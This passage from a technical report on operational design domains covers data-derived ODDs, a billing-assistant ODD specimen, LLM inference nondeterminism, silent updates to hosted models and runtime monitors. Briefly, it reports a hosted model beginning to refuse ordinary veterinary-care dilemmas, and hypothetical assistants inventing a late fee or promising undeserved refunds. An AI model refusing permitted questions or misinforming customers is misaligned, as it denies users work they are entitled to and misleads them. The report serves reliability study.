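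The method's most serious limit is that it finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. Suppose the hospital's records include hundreds of trips in low sun, and the shuttle failed to yield on some of them. The algorithm will put low sun inside the ODD unless somebody labels those conditions as out of bounds. The method can also perform poorly when data are sparse. On a synthetic domain with five parameters, the default widths and a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave a region that overlapped the true one by only 2.9 percent, while narrower bumps gave 59.1 percent. Christensen and colleagues did not test the method with shifting operating conditions or wrong labels. They present the derived domain as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case and as a supplement to expert judgment.

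Under the 10 percent budget, an operator who used the domain as a hard limit would also have to accept that a tenth of ordinary recorded conditions could trigger the fallback.

### Attaching frequencies to the conditions

Christensen and colleagues merge duplicates, deliberately removing information about how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) builds its model around that information, in effect attaching an operational profile to the ODD.

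Wiesbrock starts with a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain and their properties, and divides each property into classes such as "cold" and "warm". Choosing one class for each property defines an abstract test case. The model needs a probability for every such combination, and there are far too many to enter by hand. Wiesbrock therefore asks only for the frequency of each property on its own and a rough description of how the properties depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities.

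Suppose it snows 5 percent of the time and is cold 30 percent of the time. If snow and temperature were independent, warm snow would occur 3.5 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.70). Adding the rule that it never snows in warm weather fixes the whole table:

| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| No snow | 25% | 70% | 95% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

With more classes, many tables would fit the same totals. The modeler therefore supplies a rough function, such as a curve F(t) that gives the typical temperature T at each time of day t. Among all the joint distributions P with the right totals, the algorithm picks the one that minimizes

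Σ |T − F(t)| · P(T, t)

This keeps the probability as close to the curve as the totals allow. Because real weather does not follow a curve exactly, a noise setting spreads some of the probability to neighboring classes without changing the totals. The algorithm assembles the pieces into a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities at each node depend on the nodes before it. Engineers can then draw test cases from the network in realistic proportions.

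The rail example concerns a system that detects obstacles for a driverless train. In the model, a track has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Urban lines make up 10 percent of tracks and freight lines 40 percent, and a simple linear rule makes high-speed lines straighter. Wiesbrock adds weather, signals, road crossings, stations, woods, a train and two cars. The AI-LOK research project used scenes produced by the model as prototypes for testing an object detector in simulators.

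The example shows that building such a model is possible, but not that its frequencies are right. Wiesbrock uses equal probabilities in several places for simplicity and leaves out some obvious dependencies, such as cars slowing near a crossing. Wiesbrock also doesn't report failure rates for a real detector.

Even with a correct model, testing would require many cases. Suppose a detector must fail on less than 1 percent of demands and its true failure rate is half that. By Wiesbrock's formula, about 3,130 sampled cases would be enough to show that it meets the limit, with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. For a limit of one failure in a million demands, the number is about 32 million.

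The model is still useful for deciding what to require. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the limit, even though the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. The specification therefore has to apply the limit to each group separately.

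### Language models and general-purpose systems

A customer-support assistant has no road or weather, but its developers can go through the same four steps. Khlaaf proposes five categories of attributes for AI systems in general:

- **Application:** the field of use, such as law, finance or health.
- **Users and agents:** the end users, the people whose data the system uses, and anyone who supervises it.
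- **Vector:** the places where harm can enter or spread, from training data and sensors to interfaces.
- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, language, ethnic origin and others.
- **Assets:** what the organization needs to protect, including data, money and computing power.

Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each application of a general-purpose model, because assessing a model for every conceivable task at once would be unproductive. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design and not "generic" vehicles.

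Khlaaf's taxonomy lists attributes but sets no permitted values, so it is not yet an ODD by Shakeri's standard. Some of the attributes would also make poor limits. For example, a billing service should not exclude customers because of a disability or their ethnic origin. Protected characteristics are better used the way Wiesbrock uses skin color, to define groups for which the system has to meet its target separately.

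Here is a short specimen for an invented phone company's billing assistant. The numbers are only examples.

| Attribute | Permitted values | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| User | A logged-in residential customer asking about their own account | Login and account type |
| Task | Explain a charge, report a payment's status, open a dispute, or issue a credit of up to $50 | A classifier labels the topic; staff review a sample |
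| Language | English or Spanish | Language-detection score of at least 0.9 |
| Input | Typed text, up to 2,000 characters per message and 15 messages per conversation | Counters |
| Documents | The customer's bills from the past 24 months and the current price list | Dates and version numbers |
| Tools | Billing lookup, dispute form and credit tool, all working | Permissions and status checks |
| Data | Billing records less than 24 hours old | Timestamp |
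| Forbidden combinations | A credit on an account under fraud review; an explanation of a charge within seven days of a price change | Account flag; date |
| Anything else | Outside the ODD | None of the rows above applies |

Documents and tools are partly configuration, since the company decides which ones the assistant has. They also belong in the ODD because their condition can change during use. For example, a price list may go out of date or the billing system may stop responding.

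The row for tasks is the weakest. A login is either valid or not, but a classifier that sorts messages by topic will make mistakes and has its own ODD. Christensen and colleagues kept neural networks out of their method because a learned detector would need separate training and assurance, and another ODD. A billing assistant can hardly avoid relying on such a classifier, because no counter or timestamp shows what a customer is asking for.

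### When the domain resists specification

One objection to specifying a domain this way is that developers use machine learning precisely where they cannot write down what the system should do. If they could define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, they would not need to train a network. Wiesbrock accepts this premise and holds that the environments of such systems are too complex and varied for ordinary requirements documents. ASAM's draft also acknowledges that no list of attributes can be exhaustive.

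One reply is that specifying the conditions is easier than specifying the task. An engineer can require 1,000 lux without being able to say what makes a shape a pedestrian. ASAM's draft adds that an ODD can be complete relative to a chosen list if every attribute on it has a clear boundary. Clear boundaries make an ODD possible to check, but the list may still omit the conditions that cause failures.

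The domain can also be described with data. Christensen and colleagues do this without a formula for the boundary, and Wiesbrock suggests that a customer and a developer could agree on a distribution of test cases and a required success rate instead of detailed rules. In both approaches, somebody still has to choose the parameters. If the data include altitude and Mach number but not air temperature, no algorithm can use them to discover that the model fails on hot days.

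Kaakai and colleagues recognize that this problem has no complete solution. Monitoring may not detect novelty data during operation, because engineers who knew which feature to monitor would already have made it a parameter. They recommend searching thoroughly for parameters during development, checking the model's outputs, and revising the ODD as experience accumulates. Such a revision would add the patient with the IV stand to the shuttle's ODD, possibly only after a near miss.

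An incomplete ODD is still useful, since it lets the shuttle's operator exclude night, snow and high speed.

The objection is stronger for language models, because the most important attributes concern meaning. "My husband died in March and you are still charging him" is a billing question in English from a logged-in customer, so it satisfies every row of the specimen. But the right response may depend on the company's bereavement policy, which is not among the permitted documents. Developers can rely less on judging topics if they define as much of the boundary as possible using attributes that ordinary software can check, such as the $50 limit on credits. If the assistant misinterprets this message, the limit at least caps the credit it can wrongly issue.

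## What does fixing the configuration hold constant, and what still varies?

The billing assistant now has a written domain, but the phone company could replace its language model without breaking any rule in the table. A reliability claim also needs a fixed configuration, which for a language-model service includes much more than the weights.

### What there is to freeze

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces the varying behavior of AI agents to several layers, including the choice of each word, the computers that run the model, the text it receives, the software that turns its output into actions, and the outside systems that respond. The configuration has at least thirteen parts across these layers and the model itself, and each part that isn't fixed enlarges the effective parameter space.

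| Part | What varies if it is left free | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself, with every retraining | Keep the file and check its digital fingerprint (hash) |
| Online learning | The weights, possibly after every demand | Turn it off |
| Preprocessing | What the model receives from the same photo or message | Fix the code and the calibration |
| Prompt | The standing instructions and examples | Save the complete text that reaches the model |
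| Decoding | Which of many possible answers comes out | Fix the settings and the random seed |
| Retrieval data | The documents the model reads | Use a dated copy |
| Memory | What remains from earlier messages and users | Clear it, or save and restore it |
| Tools | The available actions and their results | Fix the list and the versions |
| Filters | Which messages the service blocks | Fix the rules and thresholds |
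| Routing | Which model answers | Send every request to the same one |
| Numerical precision | How much the arithmetic rounds | Fix the number format |
| Serving software | The order of the arithmetic; retries and time limits | Fix the versions and settings |
| Hardware | The order of the arithmetic | Fix the type and number of processors |

Some parts of a system add far more configurations than others. Routing between two models doubles the number. Memory can add a new configuration with every message, because the assistant's tenth reply depends on the nine exchanges before it. A system that updates its weights after every demand never handles two demands in the same configuration. The shuttle's pedestrian detector has no prompt or retrieved documents, so its list of parts is much shorter.

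A developer who wants to freeze a model's weights should keep the weight file as well as the training procedure. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines a trained model, including the random numbers drawn during training and the GPU driver. Even with full disclosure of the training materials, someone else might not be able to reproduce the same weights bit for bit.

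Other parts have to change while the assistant is in use. It needs the current month's bill, and fixing the random seed cannot stop a database entry from changing. The company can fix the lookup tool and treat the bill as part of the input. For testing, it can also record what each tool returned and replay those results.

A tester who saves only the question can easily fix less of the configuration than intended, because the program that sends the question may add most of the prompt. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) captured the requests that developers' command-line programs send to language models. By default, the program for Anthropic's Claude models added 17,766 characters of software-engineering instructions and descriptions of 30 tools to a simple question. At its minimum settings, it still added about 500 characters.

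### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The decoding software then picks a token. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

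In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. It rejects the common explanation that the calculations a language model uses to produce text give varying results because a GPU's many processors finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order.

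The order changes mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software divides long sums differently depending on how many requests the batch contains. The phone company's customer may therefore get a different answer at a busy time of day, even though nobody has changed the assistant.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model generated 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed in how they named Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City".

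Answers split like this when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. Another run of the same question gave "know" 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from a busy server with reference answers. Hundreds of tokens typically matched before the first difference, but most answers quickly diverged again after it.

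Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities themselves. They ran four models on four types of GPU, 50 times per setting, with other prompts filling the rest of each batch. The scores varied by similar amounts throughout, but the probabilities varied substantially only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from how scores become probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

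p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)))

A small change δ in the score difference changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, p changes by about 2.5 percentage points when it starts at 0.5, but by only about 0.1 point when it starts at 0.99.

The variation grew with batch size but was similar across models, GPUs and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues infer that some models give less repeatable answers because they have more near-ties between possible next tokens or write longer answers. All their tests used a single GPU and one number format, so a service that spreads a model over many GPUs may vary more.

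Yuan and colleagues tested how far such differences affect measured accuracy. They ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve runtime configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They did this in each of three number formats: FP32, which uses 32 bits, and BF16 and FP16, which both use 16 bits, although BF16 keeps fewer significant digits. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

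| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning model) | 4.60 | 6.00 | Almost 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer, which gives small differences more chances to grow. The 9.15 figure comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

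Higher precision makes rounding errors less likely to reverse a close choice, but it needs more memory and computing power. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and does the arithmetic in 32.

### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the GPU routines so that each request's numbers are added in the same order at any batch size, a property called batch invariance. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved routine cut this to 42 seconds, 62 percent longer than with the ordinary software.

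Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that SGLang's mode causes an average slowdown of about 34 percent. In its tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's mode is still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance* page. An earlier version of the page listed support only for newer NVIDIA GPUs, but the current one adds older NVIDIA models and some AMD and Intel hardware.

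These modes can slow every request in a batch when only one needs a deterministic answer. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, which produced 931 tokens a second in normal mode. When one of the 11 required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower routines and the rate fell to about 415.

LLM-42 first generates tokens in the fast, ordinary way. For requests that need determinism, it then recalculates the recent tokens in blocks of fixed size, so that the arithmetic always runs in the same order. It releases the tokens that match. If a token doesn't match, it goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no such correction.

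A model's answer may change on another type of GPU or another software version. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) therefore treats a replay as valid only within one fixed combination of hardware and software. Where exact repetition isn't possible, it advises engineers to measure how much the results of identical runs differ and to report no effect smaller than that. A small operator may have an easier option, since *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time.

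### When someone else runs the model

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can, in principle, fix every part in the inventory, but one that rents access to a hosted model depends on the provider to fix many of them.

| Part | Self-hosted model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company keeps the file | The provider may offer a dated or fixed version |
| Prompt, documents and tools | The company controls them | The company controls its own, but the provider or client software may add more |
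| Decoding | The company controls every setting | The company can use only the settings on offer, which may not include temperature |
| Filters and routing | The company chooses them | The provider may change its own without notice |
| Precision, serving software and hardware | The company can fix them | The provider often doesn't disclose them |

At a minimum, a customer can request a specific model version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts the name "gpt-4o", which OpenAI can point to a newer model, with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which identifies a dated snapshot. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that some providers also offer further details. The hosting company Together states the number format it uses for some models, and Replicate supplies a hash that lets a customer check that the deployed model is the one they tested.

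A model's behavior may still change while its name stays the same. Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 as part of a study of how the form of a question, such as the order of the two possible answers, affects language models' answers to moral dilemmas. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, but that routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, with "minor differences" as a result.

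Huang ran matching questions in June and August with the same settings and command-line channel, for a total of 768 trials. The channel added the same text both times, apart from dates and version numbers. With the model's reasoning switched off, the effect of printing one answer before the other roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect of asking whether the model opposed an action, instead of whether it approved, stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care. With reasoning set to low, it reasoned before answering in 59 percent of the June runs but in none of the August runs.

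Ordinary randomness would not easily explain all of this. For a baseline, Huang repeated identical prompts two to four weeks apart on two other Claude models, and the answers matched 97.5 percent of the time for one and 98.8 percent for the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave matching answers only 85.6 percent of the time over three to fourteen days, so the baseline varies by model.

The estimate of a halving is uncertain because it comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons found drops of 41 to 48 percent. Huang could not identify the cause. Whatever the cause, if the billing assistant starts refusing a type of question that it answered during testing, its failure rate has risen even though the model name is the same.

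The same model can also give different results on a provider's website and through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked xAI's Grok 4 to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudoscience. In October 2025, the website's scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. Two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75 and averaged 71.0, although xAI had documented no new version. The API's scores averaged 24.8 both times. A developer who tested only through the API would have missed the change on the website.

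Results can also vary with the tester's own setup. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reran an experiment on a hosted model and then rebuilt the measurement configuration. Rebuilding it shifted the result by about as much as the effect under study, even though the model name and time period were the same. The paper recommends tying each claim to the model identifier, dates, measuring instrument and configuration.

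*ContextEcho* (2026) puts much of this into practice. It records the identifier and testing dates for hosted models, and the software version, number format and number of GPUs for a model that its researchers ran themselves. A well-documented hosted model can still become unavailable. The provider Together retired one of the services before a follow-up test, and the researchers had to find the same version through another provider.

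Customers can also watch a model from outside for changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) tested a monitor that samples a model's answers every hour and compares them with earlier samples. The researchers made five types of change to a self-hosted model. The monitor detected each one at the next sample, except for a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 samples, during which a busy service could have answered thousands of customers.

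### What repeatability buys

Repeatability is most useful for finding and fixing faults. Suppose a customer complains that the billing assistant invented a late fee. The company can reproduce the mistake exactly if it saved the full input, the tool results and the random seed, and if the arithmetic is deterministic. It can then change the prompt and check whether the assistant responds correctly in the same conversation.

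A repeatable system does not necessarily fail less often. Suppose a company's assistant has a 2 percent chance of failing on each question, depending on the random seed. If the company picks one seed at random and keeps it, the assistant will always fail on some questions and never on the rest. Averaged over the possible seeds, the failing questions will still make up 2 percent of the questions customers ask. But a customer who repeats a failed question word for word will now get the same wrong answer. Switching from random sampling to greedy decoding can raise or lower the failure rate, but only because it changes which answers the assistant gives.

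Repeatability also saves less testing than one might expect. Suppose the company draws n questions independently from the operational profile and asks each one once. The standard error of the estimated failure rate p is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

whether the failures are random or repeatable. With 1,000 questions and a failure rate of 2 percent, it is about 0.44 percentage points in both cases. Repeatability removes the variation between runs of the same 1,000 questions. This makes it easier to compare two versions of the assistant on those questions, but it says no more about the questions that the company didn't ask.

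An agent can also be consistently wrong, like the shuttle in low sun. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 8,000 runs by agents built on four models. When an agent used only one or two different sequences of actions across repeated attempts at a task, it was right 82 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right 41 to 65 percent of the time. Consistency was therefore a useful sign of success overall, partly because easy tasks produced both. It was not a useful sign on the hardest tasks, where agents acted consistently in 61 cases and had their answers marked wrong in 52 of them. A high share of wrong answers is unsurprising there, since the researchers defined hard tasks as those that the models mostly got wrong.

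An agent can repeat one part of its behavior while another part varies. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) ran agents several times on each of 50 compliance cases. An agent using a Claude Sonnet model reached the same decision every time in 41 cases but used its tools in the same order in only 22. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B repeated its tool order in 46 cases, but its decision changed in three of them.

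Determinism also does not make a model less sensitive to the form of a question. If a rounding error can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, a change of wording can too.

### The dispute over deterministic inference

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic inference does harm. In their view, a language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and a test that looks at one answer per prompt hides the rest. They report that models which looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the prompts were reworded, and that some dangerous answers appeared only after repeated sampling. Under deterministic inference, an attack that works once also works every time. Reasoning methods that generate several solutions and take a vote lost accuracy when the model could produce only one.

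They prefer a stable distribution of answers, or answers whose meaning stays the same, to answers that match bit for bit. But they accept that exact repetition is very valuable for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and for some audits.

Their concern about testing is well founded. Suppose the billing assistant promises an undeserved refund in 1 percent of its sampled replies to a particular complaint, while its greedy reply is correct. A greedy test will never reveal the problem, but a live service that uses sampling will make about 100 such promises if it receives the complaint 10,000 times.

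However, this is an argument against testing only the greedy answer, and deterministic inference does not require greedy decoding. vLLM's example uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, and SGLang lets users set a seed for each request. The company could run the complaint with 1,000 different seeds, find about ten bad replies and reproduce each one exactly. Voting methods can also use different seeds. Varying the seed under deterministic inference preserves the variation that Joshi and colleagues want to measure and removes only the numerical noise, which they don't want either.

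Cost is a stronger reason not to make every answer deterministic. Gond and colleagues propose making answers deterministic only for tests and audits. This compromise is sensible if the company also checks that the live service fails at the same rate as the deterministic version it tested.

A company that serves only greedy answers would still be wise to look at the bad replies found by sampling. Its customers will never see them in response to that exact complaint, but if the correct reply was only slightly more probable, a customer who words the complaint a little differently may get the refund promise.

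## How are inputs, uses and actions kept inside the domain?

The operator needs to add controls to keep a system inside its ODD, because freezing the configuration and writing down the ODD do not stop anyone from using the system in the wrong conditions. Without controls, the billing assistant will answer a question about taxes, and the shuttle will drive into fog. The controls can act before a demand arises, when it arrives, while the model processes it, or just before the system acts on the result.

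Many of these controls are gates, which either accept a demand or refuse it and send it to a fallback. A gate can accept a demand that lies outside the domain, and it can refuse one that lies inside. Suppose 5 percent of demands lie outside. The system fails on 0.1 percent of the demands inside and 20 percent of those outside. The gate stops 90 percent of the outside demands, but it also wrongly stops 2 percent of the inside ones. For 100,000 demands, the result is:

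| | Demands | Failures without the gate | Demands accepted | Failures among accepted demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 95,000 | 95 | 93,100 | 93 |
| Outside the domain | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,095 | 93,600 | 193 |

The gate lowers the failure rate from about 1.1 percent to 0.21 percent, but it refuses 6.4 percent of all demands, including 1,900 that the system was built to handle. About half of the remaining failures come from the 500 demands outside the domain that the gate accepted. An engineer who tested the system only inside its domain would measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent, about half the rate that users experience.

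The calculation assumes that the demands the gate misses are no harder than the ones it stops. If whatever causes the gate to err also tends to cause the model to err, 300 of the 500 missed demands might fail instead of 100, and the failure rate would be 0.42 percent. Staff also have to take over the refused demands, and if they mishandle 1 percent of them, that adds 64 failures.

### Restricting places, times and users

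The simplest controls prevent demands outside the domain from arising. The shuttle's operator can load a map of only the hospital loop and can end service before sunset. The phone company can require a login. Ordinary software can enforce all of these rules, and engineers can verify it by ordinary means.

Tight restrictions of this kind already allow a high degree of automation. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* gives the examples of driverless subway trains and robots that work inside safety cages. Robotaxis have looser limits. Waymo needs approval from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for the areas its robotaxis serve, and its *Advice Letter 0004* records that the DMV expanded Waymo's ODD in November 2025 to include San Diego and Sacramento, among other places. Waymo also restricts when its robotaxis run. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid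 storm, flooding* (2026) reports a suspension during heavy rain on November 18, and ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports another the following week, ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving.

These controls rely on information that is easy to check but only loosely related to what causes failures. A map shows where a road is without showing whether it is flooded, and a login identifies the account without indicating what the customer will ask. A storm may arrive an hour earlier than forecast, when cars are already carrying passengers.

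### Monitoring the domain, the input and the model

A runtime monitor can check a demand once it arrives. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts such monitors into three kinds that researchers often confuse.

An ODD monitor compares current conditions with the written limits. It usually relies on instruments separate from the model, such as a GPS receiver or a rain gauge, and it applies fixed rules that engineers can verify. It cannot detect a condition that nobody listed or that no instrument measures.

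An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input with the model's training data, because models tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs. It may measure simple properties, such as an image's brightness, or use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. However, a model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

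The third kind monitors the model's internal signals or output for signs that it is making a mistake. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring, and they point out that many methods presented as OOD detection belong in this category.

On the hospital loop, a visibility sensor can detect fog, which violates the ODD. A child in a dinosaur costume at noon is within the ODD but may look unlike anyone in the training images, so an OOD monitor might flag the image. If the network misses an ordinary pedestrian in good light, neither the sensor nor the OOD monitor will flag a problem, and only a check on the model's signals or output might reveal the error.

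Familiar inputs can also lie outside the ODD. Before training, Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 runway training images against the ODD for their landing system and kept only the 7,868 that met it. An OOD monitor built from the whole set would have treated the excluded conditions as normal.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

The most common way to monitor a model is to use its own confidence. In selective prediction, the system answers only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Developers choose the threshold using examples with known answers. A higher threshold usually means fewer wrong answers but more abstentions.

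Refusing answers that score below a threshold works only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. For most of the airline customer-service agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, a threshold would have filtered out roughly the same proportion of right and wrong answers.

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of possible answers, along with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. Suppose the phone company wants to sort messages by topic and has n labeled examples that it did not use for training. For each example, it calculates how poorly the right topic fits the model's output, for instance as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that topic. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

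k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the error rate it will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and α of 5 percent, this is the 950th score. For a new message, the system lists every topic whose score is no higher than the threshold. If new messages come from the same source as the examples, the list will contain the right topic at least 95 percent of the time. The assistant can go ahead when the list has exactly one topic and pass the message to a person otherwise.

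The guarantee limits the error rate across all messages, but the rate can be higher among those the assistant acts on. Out of 1,000 messages, about 50 may have lists that omit the right topic. If 500 messages have one-topic lists and all 50 errors are among them, the assistant is wrong on 10 percent of the messages it handles. The guarantee also stops holding when new messages no longer resemble the examples, so it is weakest outside the domain, where the company most needs the assistant to abstain.

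### An experiment on landing images

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, validated it on another 1,458 images of five runways, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 different runways. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported one where there was none. A predicted box matched the true box if their overlap was at least 70 percent of their combined area.

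The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles lay within a standard landing approach. The input monitor measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flagged any image with an extreme value. The model monitor recorded the ranges of the model's internal values during correct detections in training, and flagged values outside those ranges.

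In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all the test images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong, refused | Wrong, accepted | Correct, refused | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Input distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
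| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the share of images that had a wrong output and were still accepted fell by almost half. Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement one another, because together they caught nearly as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone.

Most of the improvement, however, came from refusing so many images. The three monitors together refused 40.8 percent of them, which cut the share of all images that were accepted despite a wrong output from 20.2 to 10.5 percent. Refusing the same number at random would have cut it to about 12 percent. Among the accepted images, which are the ones a pilot would rely on, the error rate fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 percent.

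An ODD boundary may not separate good performance from bad. The detector was wrong on about 22 percent of the images the ODD monitor rejected and about 20 percent of those it accepted, so the limits on position and angle had little to do with where the detector failed. The model monitor was better at catching errors, since the detector was wrong on about 38 percent of the images that monitor rejected.

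In a second test, the researchers degraded the images with noise, fog, blur and excess brightness. The ODD monitor could not detect the degradation because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The input monitor rejected 99.8 percent of the images with mild noise. This stopped nearly all the errors but also discarded nearly all of the 68 percent of images that the detector had handled correctly. The input monitor missed many more errors on images with a medium blur that resembled frosted glass. The detector was wrong on 38.6 percent of these images, but the monitor rejected only 19.4 percent, about the same share as for the original images.

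These monitors were deliberately simple and ran on a small detector, so more advanced methods would probably perform better. A real aircraft would also receive a sequence of images instead of single images. Dario and colleagues still conclude that current monitors refuse too many good inputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Limiting outputs and tools

An operator can also restrict what the system does with its answer, without restricting the input. The billing assistant's $50 limit on credits does this, but it doesn't limit how many wrongful credits the assistant can issue. A thousand wrongful credits of $40 would cost the company $40,000, so the assistant also needs a limit per account and a limit on the daily total.

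Another output check requires several of a model's outputs to agree. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A neural network checks each camera image for the sign, and the system confirms the sign only after enough detections within 12 successive images.

Suppose the network falsely detects a sign in 1 percent of images and the system requires three detections in a window of 12 images. If the errors were independent, a false confirmation would occur in only about one window in 5,000. But successive images look much alike. If a red poster on a hangar causes a false detection in one image, it may do so in all 12, and the three-detection rule would not prevent a false confirmation.

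An operator can restrict an agent's tools as well as its answers. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a language-model agent needs separate checks at three stages, because some of the information the checks need doesn't exist at earlier stages. Their example is a care robot that a caregiver sends to Rooms 12, 15 and 18.

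The first check compares the plan with the caregiver's instructions and the rules. It would reject, for example, a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The second check uses current sensor data to decide whether the robot is inside its ODD. This check blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor. It also sets how much autonomy the robot has, which tools it may use and how long it may act before the next checkpoint. The third check runs continuously while the robot moves.

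Bensalem and colleagues show how to combine the checks into one figure. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all of them hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

even if their failures are related. Three guarantees of 99 percent therefore give at least 97 percent. The difficulty is in finding the three probabilities. An agent's steps depend on one another, and Bensalem and colleagues list the estimation of such figures from dependent records among the open problems.

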